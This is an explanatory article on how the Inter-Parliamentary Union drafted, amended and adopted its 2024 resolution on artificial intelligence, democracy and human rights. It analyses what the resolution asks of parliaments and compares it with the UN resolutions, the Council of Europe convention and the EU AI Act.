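# The Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 resolution on artificial intelligence, democracy and human rights

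## What is the IPU committee, and how did it come to write a resolution on AI?

On 17 October 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organization of national parliaments, unanimously adopted a resolution titled "The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights and the rule of law". It came from the IPU's Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights (the Committee), where two members of parliament, Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania, led the work on it for about a year. In the resolution, legislators set out what they and their peers should do about AI. It is not a treaty and does not bind governments, so its influence depends on who belongs to the IPU, how the members make decisions, and what they do with the text at home.

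### The IPU and its members

A small group of parliamentarians founded the IPU at a conference in Paris in 1889. It is based in Geneva, and its members are parliaments rather than individual parliamentarians. Under the IPU's *Statutes and Rules* (2025), the parliament of any sovereign state may apply if that parliament conforms with the state's laws, but a federation can join only through its federal parliament. International bodies such as the European Parliament and the Arab Parliament can become associate members.

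The IPU (2026) counts 184 of the world's 189 national parliaments as members. It had 181 members when the Assembly adopted the resolution, according to *The Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union leads the Inter-Parliamentary Union's resolution* (2024), a news release by the IPU's Canadian members. Only 129 member parliaments sent delegations to the October 2024 meeting (IPU, 2024). Nine parliaments on the IPU's *Members* page, including those of Haiti, Honduras and El Salvador, have temporarily lost their rights because they owe three or more years of contributions. Afghanistan and Myanmar attend without a vote.

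The United States is absent from the IPU. Congress was one of the founding members, according to the IPU's British group (BGIPU, 2021), but it sent its last full bipartisan delegation in 1994. The Secretary of State gave formal notice of its departure in 2000, and the IPU suspended it in 2003 for not paying its contributions. Its absence matters more for AI than for most subjects because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. Congress has more direct power over them than any other legislature, but it had no vote on the IPU's AI resolution.

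American critics of the IPU object to some of its members. In *Why the United States Should Not Join the Inter-Parliamentary Union*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that organizations of this kind admitted states that did not share their founding values and ended up backing the opposite values. The IPU's leaders regard its broad membership as central to its purpose. At the opening of the March 2024 Assembly, its Secretary General, Martin Chungong, described the meeting as a place where parliamentarians from across political and ideological divides could listen to one another. This breadth makes agreement on the AI resolution more striking, but it also means the text had to be acceptable to parliaments with very different ideas of democracy and human rights.

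Member parliaments meet twice a year in an Assembly. Each may send up to eight of its members, or ten if the country has at least 100 million people. Every parliament has ten votes, plus up to thirteen more depending on population, so India can cast 23 votes and San Marino ten. A delegation may split its votes if its members disagree. A delegation that has included only one sex for two sessions in a row loses one seat and two votes. The Assembly votes by roll call unless nobody opposes a decision, so unanimity can mean only that nobody objected.

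### The Committee and the route of a resolution

Four standing committees prepare texts for the IPU Assembly, covering peace and international security, sustainable development, democracy and human rights, and United Nations affairs. The Committee on Democracy and Human Rights is numbered third, so its papers carry the code C-III. According to the Canadian Group of the IPU, it deals with challenges relating to democracy and human rights from the parliamentary perspective, such as youth participation and the protection of children. Besides drafting resolutions, the Committee can commission research, hold hearings, organize field missions and review what members have done about earlier resolutions.

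A bureau plans each committee's work. IPU members form six geopolitical groups: African, Arab, Asia-Pacific, Eurasia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the largely Western "Twelve Plus". Each group has three seats on the bureau, and no more than two of the three may go to candidates of the same sex. The presidents of the IPU's bureaux for women and for young parliamentarians also sit on the committee's bureau, bringing it to twenty members.

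A resolution typically takes a year. Any member parliament can propose a subject. The bureau hears the proposers and recommends a subject, which may be one of the proposals, a merger of several or one of its own. The Committee then chooses the subject, and the Assembly appoints co-rapporteurs, the members of parliament who write the draft and steer it through the Committee. After experts address the Committee and delegations debate the subject, the co-rapporteurs submit a draft with an explanatory memorandum. The draft opens with preambular paragraphs, which give reasons, and continues with numbered operative paragraphs, which set out what parliaments and others should do.

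Members then propose amendments, which are currently due 21 days before the Assembly opens. The Forum of Women Parliamentarians and the Forum of Young Parliamentarians have extra time to propose amendments that add a gender or youth perspective. Amendments may add, delete or modify words but may not change the scope or nature of the draft. The Committee settles the text by a majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and a tied proposal fails. The text then goes to the Assembly for a final vote.

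The IPU's *Guide to drafting IPU resolutions* describes a resolution as "not legally binding" but as a powerful political statement and a mandate for the IPU itself to act on the subject. Article 7 of the Statutes nevertheless obliges each member to submit IPU resolutions to its own parliament "in the most appropriate form", pass them to its government, stimulate their implementation, and inform the IPU's secretariat of the steps taken and the results. These duties were already in the IPU's *Statutes and Rules* (2019), so they applied to the AI resolution from the day it was adopted.

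Some delegations formally meet their obligation under Article 7. A Kenyan delegation cited the article when it laid the resolutions of the 134th Assembly before its parliament. But the obligation is weak, because each parliament decides what form is appropriate and Article 7 carries no penalty. By contrast, a parliament that falls two years behind with its contributions loses its votes under Article 5.

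### Luanda and the three workshops

The AI resolution began at the 147th Assembly, held in Luanda, Angola, from 23 to 27 October 2023, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT. *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights and the rule of law*, an explanatory memorandum by Rempel Garner and Lugangira (2024), traces it to a debate there among interested delegates who wanted to narrow the gap between the technology and the pace of legislative oversight.

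The IPU was already considering AI in connection with weapons. Gulf Times, in *Shura Council takes part in inaugural ceremony of IPU assembly in Luanda*, reported an expert hearing on autonomous weapons and AI at the same Assembly. That work led to a separate resolution, "Addressing the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence", which the Standing Committee on Peace and International Security prepared and the 148th Assembly adopted in March 2024. The IPU's other AI resolution that year came from a different committee and dealt mainly with democratic institutions and rights.

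Rempel Garner sat on the executive committee of the Canadian Group. Lugangira and the IPU's President, Tulia Ackson, were both members of Tanzania's National Assembly. Both co-rapporteurs pressed for the Global South to have a stronger voice in AI regulation. Lugangira also raised the monetization and abuse of personal data, deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) and online violence against women. Rempel Garner put more stress on consensus and wanted parliamentarians to join other stakeholders in a united effort to maximize the benefits of AI while "mitigating risks to humanity".

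In December 2023 they decided to teach before they drafted. They planned three online workshops for members of parliament:

- On 22 January 2024 Rempel Garner moderated a session on recent advances in AI. The speakers were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the founder of the Montreal research institute Mila, and Inma Martinez of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative.
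- On 15 February Lugangira moderated a session on the effects of AI on society, including labour, human rights and warfare. It featured the economist Joel Blit, Tawfik Jelassi of the UN's educational and cultural agency UNESCO, and Philip Thigo, an adviser to Kenya's government and a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.
- On 6 March Denis Naughten of Ireland, who chaired the IPU's Working Group on Science and Technology, moderated a session on regulation around the world, with officials from the Bahamas, the European Commission and the UN.

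Lugangira later told the Committee that 204, 101 and 147 parliamentarians had joined the three sessions, from 110 national parliaments. In its background note for the March debate, *Debate preparatorio sobre la Resolución El impacto de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), the IPU said such teaching was necessary because many parliamentarians lacked the knowledge to judge how to respond to AI. The note listed risks ranging from fake nude images and manipulated elections to events that could lead to human extinction.

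### The debate of March 2024

The Committee held its preparatory debate in Geneva on the morning of 25 March 2024, during the 148th Assembly. The summary records (IPU, 2024) condense each speech to about a paragraph, which is enough to show where delegations stood.

Two UN officials spoke before the delegations. Tomas Lamanauskas, of the International Telecommunication Union, focused on unequal access. About 2.6 billion people were still offline, and in a survey by his agency about 60% of the countries that replied had no AI strategy and 83% had no AI regulations. Prateek Sibal of UNESCO described seven ways to regulate AI. Legislators could state principles without enforcing them, leave the detail to technical standards, let companies test products under supervision in "sandboxes", or adapt existing laws in areas such as health and finance. They could also impose duties in proportion to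 risk, as the EU does in its AI Act, start from the human rights at stake, or prohibit and punish. Sibal sharply contrasted the risk-based and rights-based approaches, because under the rights-based approach nobody should weigh human rights against risks at all. He recommended no single approach and thought countries could combine them.

About thirty delegations followed, and nearly all described AI as both useful and dangerous. Many spent much of their time on their own national strategies. The Saudi delegate, for instance, cited an index that ranked her country's government strategy first in the world. Delegates were more informative when they disagreed about who should make the rules.

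Türkiye's Ms Oncu, who told the Committee that AI had made life more accessible for her as a person with a disability, wanted binding international regulation with sanctions. The Arab Parliament and the United Arab Emirates also favoured an international agreement. Iran's delegate warned against turning the laws of some states into models for others, and wanted each country to legislate from its own experience. China's Tian Xuejun took a position between these, calling for a universally recognized governance framework that respected national governance. He also objected to "exclusive blocs" and unilateral coercive measures that hold back other countries' AI development. Japan asked the drafters to consider every regulatory approach. One text could probably have satisfied all of these delegations only by leaving the choice of instrument largely to each parliament.

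Delegates repeatedly raised elections and disinformation. Germany's delegate noted that more than 60 countries would hold parliamentary elections in 2024. Indonesia's delegate described fake videos of the country's President speaking various languages. The Dutch delegate reported that the House of Representatives had told the cabinet to draft a law penalizing the use of AI to influence politics. Benin's delegate feared an "algocracy", a state in which companies and governments hand decisions over to machines.

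J.K. Waweru of Kenya raised a different problem, the data from which AI systems learn. He said that much African knowledge passes by word of mouth and is missing from the internet, where developers collect their data. He wondered whether languages, beliefs and cultures that are absent online would die out. Rempel Garner singled out his speech when she summed up. The delegate from Bangladesh recalled Amnesty International's reports that Facebook's algorithm had stoked hatred before the massacres of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and asked the UN agencies and the Committee to help his country write an AI law.

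Bahrain's delegate took one of the most restrictive positions, calling for a halt to the sale and use of AI that can identify faces and predict behaviour until suitable regulations existed. Ukraine's delegate compared technological progress in the hands of totalitarian regimes to nuclear weapons, and named Russia as one of those regimes.

Few speakers told the co-rapporteurs what to put in the draft. Among those who did, the Arab Parliament wanted the resolution to urge AI legislation, national policy bodies and dedicated parliamentary committees. Indonesia wanted it to refer to the AI principles of UNESCO and the OECD (an organization of mostly rich economies) and to address ethics and human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Indonesia also asked that it cover autonomous weapons, although the Standing Committee on Peace and International Security was handling that subject at the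 same Assembly. In closing, Lugangira hoped that discussion of the draft would produce proposals for a global AI standard.

A workshop on AI the same afternoon covered similar themes. Participants did not want a handful of multinational companies in the Global North to dictate government policy. Ackson told them that parliaments had to build a regulatory framework "almost from scratch", which was an overstatement. Sibal had reported that morning that 31 countries passed 123 laws mentioning AI between 2016 and 2022, and that older laws on data protection and access to information already applied to parts of it. Lamanauskas's survey figures support Ackson's broader point that most countries had no rules specific to AI.

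### The complaint to the UN and the July draft

Also in March, the co-rapporteurs sent written comments on behalf of the IPU to the UN Secretary-General's advisory body about its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. They argued that parliaments connect internationally agreed principles to people's lives, since parliaments pass the laws and oversee the governments that carry them out. They complained that governments too often negotiated with one another without properly consulting their legislatures, and said that gaps in implementation were the logical result. They asked the advisory body to insist on a role for parliaments at the national, regional and international levels.

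The complaint was an old one at the IPU and not specific to AI. Chungong had made the same point about peace agreements in his speech at the opening of the Assembly that month. The argument is practical: a legislature that first sees an agreement after its government has signed it has little chance to shape the terms and less reason to quickly pass the laws needed to implement it. Rempel Garner and Lugangira gave no example of an AI agreement that had failed in this way, and in early 2024 few had existed long enough to do so.

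They submitted their draft resolution and the explanatory memorandum on 25 July 2024, eleven weeks before the 149th Assembly. The draft then went to the member parliaments for amendment.

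## How did the amendments change the draft?

The co-rapporteurs' July draft, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (Rempel Garner and Lugangira, 2024), had 10 preambular and nine operative paragraphs on two pages. The text the Committee approved on 16 October, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (IPU, 2024), has 15 preambular and 25 operative paragraphs and is more than three times as long. All nine of the draft's operative paragraphs remain in some form, and the other 16 are new.

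### The amendments and the three sittings

Twenty-six parliaments proposed 194 amendments, and the Forum of Women Parliamentarians added three. The IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024), a 25-page document dated 10 October, lists the parliaments' 194 amendments and names each proposer. Nearly half came from five parliaments: Thailand (22), France (20), South Africa (18), Sweden (16) and Nicaragua (15). China and Switzerland filed only two each, but the Committee used wording from both of China's, and one of Switzerland's led to perhaps the most important change in the resolution.

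Only a small part of the IPU's membership proposed amendments, and eleven of the proposers were European. South Africa and South Sudan were the only ones from Africa, and Argentina and Nicaragua the only ones from Latin America. The co-rapporteurs' own parliaments proposed none. Indonesia, Nicaragua and Pakistan filed amendments, but the IPU's *Results of the proceedings* (2024) does not list them among the delegations at the Assembly. Some of Nicaragua's ideas reached the final text, although apparently no one from its parliament was in Geneva to argue for them.

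The Committee met from 14 to 16 October, chaired by its Vice-President, A. Torosyan of Armenia. Lugangira took part remotely. The IPU's programme scheduled the debate and the start of drafting for the first day, the rest of the drafting for the second, and only the adoption of the text for the third. Members drafted in plenary, so the whole Committee could take part, whereas the Assembly gave that week's emergency resolution, on multilateralism, to a drafting group of eleven delegations.

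The women's forum discussed the draft on 13 October. According to the French delegation's report, *Compte rendu de la participation du Groupe français de l'Union interparlementaire*, the forum chose Véronique Riotton of France to present its amendments to the Committee. She and three French colleagues also argued for their parliament's proposals.

The co-rapporteurs presented a revised draft at the final sitting. The *Results* contain no votes on individual amendments and no reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Comparing the amendments with the approved text can show which ideas were adopted, and often who proposed the wording, but any explanation of why a proposal failed is inference.

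### From "quickly develop" to "adopt or maintain"

The co-rapporteurs' central request in the July draft, in operative paragraph 3, was for parliaments to "quickly develop strong legal frameworks and policies" for AI and to contribute to global standards. This became paragraph 4 of the approved text, under which parliaments should "effectively and transparently adopt or maintain" such frameworks.

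Eight parliaments had tried to change the paragraph:

- Iran wanted to replace it with a call to refrain from laws that widen digital divides or disrupt the AI supply chain.
- Russia wanted the work on global standards to concern "fair international technical standards", set within the IPU and other specialized platforms.
- France and Thailand wanted to specify that the legal frameworks were national ones.
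- Nicaragua proposed a list of principles, including transparency, equity and data protection.
- India wanted parliaments to "show urgency in developing" the frameworks.
- Azerbaijan wanted them to respond to challenges "effectively".
- Switzerland proposed "adopt or maintain".

The Committee adopted Switzerland's verbs but not most of its other changes. Switzerland had also wanted parliaments to coordinate with existing efforts on global standards, but the Committee kept the co-rapporteurs' request that parliaments contribute to those efforts. The word "effectively" may have come from Azerbaijan. Nobody had proposed "transparently" for this paragraph of the draft, but it may reflect Nicaragua's list.

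Under the draft, every parliament was supposed to act soon, but the approved text allows a parliament to comply by keeping its existing laws if it considers them strong enough. The new wording is defensible, because the co-rapporteurs had themselves noted in the preamble that countries might have laws they could adapt. But it also makes it much harder to identify a parliament that has failed to comply.

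The phrase "adopt or maintain" also appears in the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI. In one of its amendments, Germany cited the treaty's commitment to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". Switzerland, a Council of Europe member, may have borrowed the phrase from the treaty, but its amendment includes no explanation.

The Committee also removed urgent wording elsewhere. The co-rapporteurs had invited parliaments to "urgently review" their laws for loopholes, which the Committee changed to "give priority to reviewing", a phrase from a Swedish amendment. The co-rapporteurs were "alarmed" at the effects of AI on democracy and human rights, but the Committee, following India, merely noted them. In the operative paragraphs, "urgent" now applies only to measures against gaps in digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills,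 and "accelerate" only to parliaments' efforts against violations of privacy. The preamble still contains a complaint about the slow pace of global rule-making on AI.

The IPU's publicity did not reflect the change. The IPU announced in a press release, *Global parliamentary community recommits to multilateralism for peace* (2024), that the resolution urged parliaments to "swiftly develop and implement" robust legal frameworks. All four key demands listed in the release have counterparts in the July draft, and nothing from the sixteen new paragraphs appears, so its writer probably worked from the draft. The IPU's British group (BGIPU) repeated the sentence in *Global parliamentary community recommits to multilateralism for peace, justice & sustainability*.

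The Canadian Group of the IPU came closer with "adopt or strengthen", which it used in its news release and later in its *Report of the Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union*. This wording still overstates the demand, since a parliament can maintain a law without strengthening it.

### Whose words went in

Most of the sixteen new operative paragraphs follow one parliament's proposal so closely that their origin is clear.

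| Paragraph | Subject | Proposer | What the Committee changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gaps in digital infrastructure and skills | Romania | Nothing |
| 5 | Transparency, accountability and redress | France | Specified violations "by AI technology" |
| 7 | Gender-based violence through AI | Probably the women's forum | Unknown |
| 8 | Women and girls in science and technology | Romania | Nothing |
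| 9 | Discrimination from biased data and algorithms | France | Nothing |
| 12 | Languages and cultures | South Africa | Almost nothing |
| 14 | Training and specialized bodies for parliaments | Romania | Added wording close to Thailand's on sharing knowledge |
| 15 | Jobs | Bahrain | Moved it from the preamble and added education and training, which Sweden had proposed |
| 16 | Public awareness | South Sudan | Almost nothing |
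| 18 | Surveillance and biometric categorization | Thailand | Minor wording |
| 19 | "Decoupling" of data and models | Germany | Minor wording |
| 20 | Independent research | Sweden | Cut the reference to political and commercial interests |
| 21 | Research on health, education and climate | Bahrain | Nothing |
| 22 | Disclosure by companies | Bahrain | Nothing |
| 23 | Cybersecurity standards | Bahrain | Nothing |
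| 24 | Parliamentary input to international processes | Romania | Extended it beyond the UN |

The women's forum is the most likely source of paragraph 7, but this is an inference, because the list of 10 October does not include the forum's three amendments. None of the 194 amendments listed resembles paragraph 7 or the preambular paragraph on deepfakes that silence women in politics, and the French delegation's report describes a discussion in the forum about technology that amplifies violence against women.

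In paragraph 24, Romania proposed that the IPU explore ways to give parliamentary input to the planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance and other UN processes. This addressed a complaint that the co-rapporteurs had made to the UN's advisory body but left out of their July draft. The Committee removed the dialogue's name and widened the proposal to cover multilateral organizations in general.

South Africa's paragraph on languages addresses J.K. Waweru's concern in March about cultures that are absent online. Bahrain's delegate had wanted a halt on facial recognition, and the closest the Committee came was Thailand's paragraph on surveillance. That paragraph is much milder because it concerns "unwarranted" political surveillance and leaves open who decides what is warranted.

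The Committee made the draft's criticism of big technology companies considerably harsher. In the draft, the co-rapporteurs had expressed alarm that these companies lobbied for rules that might mainly benefit themselves. India wanted to replace this with a call for companies to work together on safe and trustworthy AI, and South Korea wanted to blame only "certain" companies. The Committee instead added Germany's charge that the companies assert control over training data, and so over the future development of AI. It also added Thailand's list of further offences, including the manipulation of personal data and unethical marketing. These additions, along with Bahrain's demand that companies disclose how they use data and make decisions, make it hard to describe the amendments simply as a weakening of the draft.

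China supplied the opening words of the resolution, which reaffirm international law and the UN Charter and recall the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It had proposed them to replace the co-rapporteurs' opening sentence on the opportunities and challenges of AI, but the Committee kept both. Iran's alternative opening would have stressed the sovereign equality of states and self-determination. The Committee also took from China's other amendment the idea that AI policy should serve well-being and sustainable development.

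The Committee also added references to sovereignty. The co-rapporteurs had asked parliaments to look for loopholes in their protections for democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Nicaragua proposed adding state sovereignty and the people's self-determination to that list, and the Committee accepted only sovereignty. It also wrote in the preamble that any initiative to regulate AI should recognize national sovereignty, which resembles another of Nicaragua's amendments. The preamble also includes Germany's concern about the lack of a globally agreed framework, so it reflects both sides of the March debate over who should make the rules.

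Germany's paragraph on "decoupling" calls for preventing the world's data sets and AI models from splitting into separate systems. Germany cited censorship and the "walling in" of individual systems as its reasons. The paragraph does not cover chips or other equipment, which the amendments on sanctions dealt with.

### What the Committee left out

Four parliaments tried to have the resolution mention the Framework Convention, but none succeeded. France and Romania wanted to welcome it as the first binding international treaty on AI, and Lithuania wanted to add that it could become the global standard. Germany wanted to replace the paragraph on loopholes with one recalling the treaty and encouraging all states to sign. The Groupe français de l'UIP acknowledged the failure but took some comfort in paragraph 5, which includes transparency, accountability and redress, all principles of the treaty.

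The Committee seems to have avoided naming any AI agreement, so reluctance among non-European members to endorse a European treaty may not fully explain that treaty's omission. Romania, Thailand and Pakistan wanted to cite recent UN General Assembly resolutions on AI. Austria wanted to cite the IPU's own resolution on autonomous weapons, and the Philippines wanted to cite a summit on military AI. The resolution includes none of these references. Romania had also proposed to welcome the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, for its balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach. The Committee kept this description but applied it to unnamed "ongoing initiatives".

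Several practical demands also failed:

- Germany proposed compulsory watermarking of AI-generated content, meaning a mark that identifies its origin. The Committee called only for tools that help people verify where content comes from.
- France wanted regulatory bodies to supervise the development of AI. The "specialized bodies" in paragraph 14 are a means for parliaments to strengthen their own capacity and need not regulate anything.
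- Finland wanted responsible officials to supervise any AI system that public authorities use, and the logic of such systems to be transparent to the public.
- Thailand wanted "an adequate degree of human oversight" of decisions by algorithms.

These proposals may have failed partly because they were too specific for parliaments with very different legal systems. But the Committee accepted equally specific demands from Bahrain, such as standards requiring companies to disclose their use of data.

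The most surprising omission is elections. Delegates had raised them repeatedly in March, and Bahrain proposed legal mechanisms to protect them from falsified information. France wanted parliaments to act against disinformation campaigns that mislead, divide and destabilize societies. Denmark and Thailand wanted to add disinformation to the kinds of AI-generated content that legislators should stop people from distributing. None of these proposals appears in the 25 operative paragraphs, which mention neither elections nor disinformation. The preamble does not mention elections either. It twice describes disinformation as a threat to democratic institutions, partly in South Africa's words, but the resolution asks parliaments for no specific action against it.

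The French delegation nevertheless reported that the Committee had adopted its amendments on disinformation campaigns and on the use of AI to control populations, though neither appears in France's wording. The delegation may have counted an amendment as adopted if its subject was kept in another country's wording, or the Committee may have accepted the French wording before the co-rapporteurs merged it with other proposals.

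The Committee also left out criticism aimed at other states. Iran wanted to object to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, and Russia to sanctions on AI systems and equipment. China had made a similar complaint in March but did not propose an amendment on it. Sweden wanted to accuse "totalitarian states" and technology companies of lobbying for rules that suited them, and to warn that such regimes might use AI to promote their own agenda. The need for consensus is a plausible explanation for these omissions, since the states criticized could have objected.

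### The adoption

The Committee approved the revised draft by acclamation on 16 October. The next day Rempel Garner and Lugangira presented it to the Assembly, which adopted it unanimously. The adopted version, the IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024), differs from the Committee's draft only in small language corrections.

Neither this version nor the *Results* contains a reservation about the AI resolution. At the same closing sitting, Argentina, Palestine and Russia voiced reservations about the process behind the emergency resolution. The IPU recorded these even though all three endorsed the text, so it would probably have recorded any formal reservation about the AI resolution too. But unanimity does not show that every delegation supported every paragraph. Russia, for example, had asked the Committee to delete the paragraph on tools for checking where online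 content comes from. The Committee kept and expanded it, and Russia still let the resolution pass.

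## What does the resolution ask for, and how does it compare with other international texts?

Twelve of the 25 operative paragraphs in the text the IPU put to its Assembly ask parliaments to act, and paragraph 24 is addressed only to the IPU. The other twelve don't say who should act, although paragraphs 5 and 10 clearly concern legislation. No paragraph sets a deadline. The resolution doesn't define AI or explain what makes a legal framework "strong" or a use "responsible". It also creates no reporting duty, so members have only their general duty under Article 7 of the IPU's Statutes to tell the secretariat what they have done. Anyone checking whether a parliament has complied must devise a test, and compliance is much easier to test for some paragraphs than for others.

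### Laws and redress

Parliaments can meet the resolution's central request, in paragraph 4, by keeping laws they already have, so those laws need to be judged for adequacy. Paragraph 5 helps by listing what legal frameworks for AI should contain: transparency requirements, accountability for the public and private bodies that use AI, and recourse for people whose rights the technology violates.

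If a welfare office used AI to screen claims and wrongly rejected one, a law that fits paragraph 5 would let the claimant find out that the office had used AI, hold the office responsible and challenge the decision. A lawyer could check any country's statutes for these rights. Paragraph 5 applies accountability to those who use AI systems but does not mention those who build them.

Under paragraph 6, parliaments should prioritize reviewing existing laws for loopholes, together with civil society and researchers. A published review or a committee inquiry would be good evidence that a parliament has done this. Paragraph 22 covers standards that require companies to disclose how they use data and how their AI applications reach decisions. It does not specify whether a parliament, a regulator or a technical body should set them. The simplest way to tell whether a country has such standards is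 to check whether a company that refuses to disclose this information breaks any rule.

### Women, deepfakes and discrimination

The resolution's most easily checked request is in paragraph 10, which asks lawmakers to prevent both the creation and the distribution of deepfake intimate images. A country that punishes only the people who share them meets only part of the request. The IPU has since published a guide urging lawmakers to act faster against such images, according to BGIPU's *Activities*. The rest of paragraph 10 concerns AI-generated content that spreads hate speech or incites violence. This part is harder to apply because countries define hate speech very differently and some governments use hate speech laws against their critics.

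The other paragraphs in this group ask parliaments for broader changes. Paragraph 7 covers gender-based violence that AI generates or facilitates, and lists content moderation, ways to report abuse and procedures for removing illegal content. Private companies run most of the platforms concerned, so a parliament would usually have to regulate those companies. Under paragraph 8, parliaments should promote laws and policies that help girls and women enter and lead in science and technology. Enrolment and employment figures could show whether their numbers had risen, but it would be harder to tell whether a law was the reason.

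Paragraph 9 invites parliaments to ensure that AI does not perpetuate discrimination from biased data and algorithms. No parliament can guarantee that, so a more realistic test is whether the law requires anyone to check for discrimination, for example by comparing how often a hiring system wrongly rejects men and women.

### Privacy, surveillance and security

Paragraph 11 calls for tools to verify the origin and authenticity of AI-generated content and for the protection of personal data, but it does not make anyone in particular responsible for either. Companies could meet much of it by releasing good software, even if parliaments did nothing.

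Under paragraph 18, parliaments themselves should speed up their efforts against violations of privacy by "unacceptable AI practices". Its examples include AI-enabled surveillance and biometric categorization (sorting people by their physical features), but it gives no complete list of unacceptable practices. A law that bans such practices, or requires police to get a court's permission to use them, would be evidence of compliance. Paragraph 23 calls for cybersecurity standards to protect AI systems and personal data from attack, but does not specify who should write them.

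### Parliaments' own capacity

Compliance is easiest to measure for paragraphs 13, 14, 16 and 17, because courses, committees and hours of debate can be counted, though a parliament could do well on all these counts without changing any law. Under paragraph 13, parliaments should give debates on AI a high priority and keep their policies in line with the technology. Paragraph 14 lists training for members and staff, specialized bodies, new kinds of dialogue with outside experts and companies, and platforms for parliaments to share what they learn. Paragraph 16 calls on parliaments to work with governments to make citizens aware of AI's effects, and paragraph 17 calls for continuing education on its uses and risks.

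None of the resolution's 25 paragraphs explicitly asks parliaments to oversee how their governments use AI. The closest is paragraph 5, which deals with the accountability of public bodies. Thailand had proposed more parliamentary scrutiny of government algorithms, according to *El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en la democracia* (IPU, 2024), a Spanish translation of the amendments. Nevertheless, the IPU's concept note for a debate in April 2025 described the resolution as calling for parliamentary oversight (IPU, 2025).

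### Inequality, work and research

Paragraphs 1 to 3 call for international cooperation that narrows technological gaps between nations, urgent measures on digital infrastructure and skills, and equal participation of all countries in debates on AI standards. Much of this is beyond the power of any single parliament. Internet access data and standards bodies' attendance lists could show progress. A parliament's own contribution would appear mainly in its budget, as money for domestic networks or foreign aid.

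Under paragraph 12, which is more specific, parliaments should promote AI systems that protect linguistic and cultural diversity. For example, a parliament could test how well the systems its government buys work in the country's smaller languages. Under paragraph 19, parliaments and the IPU need only "advocate" against the decoupling of data sets and AI models, which they could do with a few speeches.

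Paragraph 15 calls for strategies for dealing with AI's effects on the labour market, including training and support for people who lose out to automation. A strategy with a budget would be reasonable evidence of compliance. Spending could also show whether a country promotes research on epidemics, public health, education and climate change, the priorities in paragraph 21. Paragraph 20 only notes "the need for independent research" and asks for no action.

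### How other texts compare

By October 2024 governments had already agreed several texts on AI. The table compares the most relevant ones with the 2024 resolution.

| Text | Who adopted it | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 resolution | IPU Assembly, October 2024 | No | Parliaments and the IPU | None |
| Framework Convention | Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, May 2024 | Yes, once in force, for those that ratify it | States and the EU | Reports to a conference of the parties; national oversight bodies |
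| Resolution 78/265 | UN General Assembly, March 2024 | No | UN member states | None |
| Resolution 78/311 | UN General Assembly, July 2024 | No | UN member states | None |
| Global Digital Compact | UN member states, September 2024 | No | Governments, with roles for companies and others | None, but the UN reviews progress |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024 | Yes | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Regulators can impose fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices |

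The 2024 resolution most resembles the UN texts. Resolution 78/265, which the United States proposed, promotes safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. Resolution 78/311, a Chinese initiative, is about helping developing countries build AI capacity. The UN Development Programme's *Parliaments at the heart of governing responsible AI* describes the Global Digital Compact as a call for a shared vision of digital governance based on equity, human rights and inclusive participation. Paragraphs 1 to 3 of the IPU's text cover many of the same topics. The IPU's main addition is to turn these aims into requests to legislators, who pass laws and approve budgets.

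The Framework Convention is closer to the 2024 resolution in subject, since it also deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. It enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. Unlike the 2024 resolution, it requires states that join to report within two years on how they are carrying it out.

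The resolution is broader than the Framework Convention in one respect. Under the Convention, states may exempt activities that protect their national security, whereas paragraph 18 of the resolution, on political surveillance, has no such exception. This advantage is weak because the resolution is not binding, so governments have less need for exceptions.

The Committee's decision not to mention the Framework Convention also made the resolution harder to monitor. Many governments need their parliament's approval to ratify a treaty. A request to consider ratification would have given those parliaments a specific task, and a vote would have shown whether they had done it.

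Unlike all of these, the EU AI Act directly binds the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI. The Act lists the practices it bans, whereas paragraph 18 of the resolution gives only examples of "unacceptable" ones. The Act also treats AI systems meant to influence voters as high-risk, and the Framework Convention obliges states to protect their democratic processes. The 2024 resolution has no operative paragraph on elections.

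Four of the six texts in the table are not binding. Martin Chungong, then the IPU's Secretary General, called international AI governance "fragmented and short on binding commitments" in a speech at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Chungong, 2026, *Democracy Cannot Be Automated*).

### The gap on extreme risks

Paragraph 1 calls for "mitigating risks to humanity" but does not identify the risks. The wording may result more from editing than from fear of a catastrophe. The aim in the July draft was to maximize the benefits of AI for humanity while preventing risks, and the Committee moved "humanity" from the benefits to the risks. According to the IPU's translation of the amendments, the parliaments that tried to specify the risks in this paragraph named other dangers. Thailand listed discrimination, interference with fundamental rights, problems with transparency and accountability,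 and damage to intellectual property. Azerbaijan listed risks to human dignity, peace, justice and the environment.

Neither the resolution nor any of the parliaments' published amendments deals with people losing control of advanced AI systems, AI helping someone make a biological weapon, or testing powerful models before release. Epidemics appear in paragraph 21 only as something AI research could help prevent. The cybersecurity standards in paragraph 23 would protect AI systems from hackers, but not other targets from hackers who use AI. The disclosure rules in paragraph 22 apply to deployment, so they would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use.

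These omissions were avoidable in 2024. The IPU's own background note for the March debate had mentioned human extinction. The UN General Assembly had encouraged countries in resolution 78/265 to test AI systems for risks before deployment, and the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they find. The Committee had some excuse, because its field is democracy and human rights and amendments may not change the scope of a draft. Parliaments can justify acting on new dangers by citing paragraph 13, under which their policies should keep up with the technology, but the resolution gives them no advice on what to do about a dangerous model.

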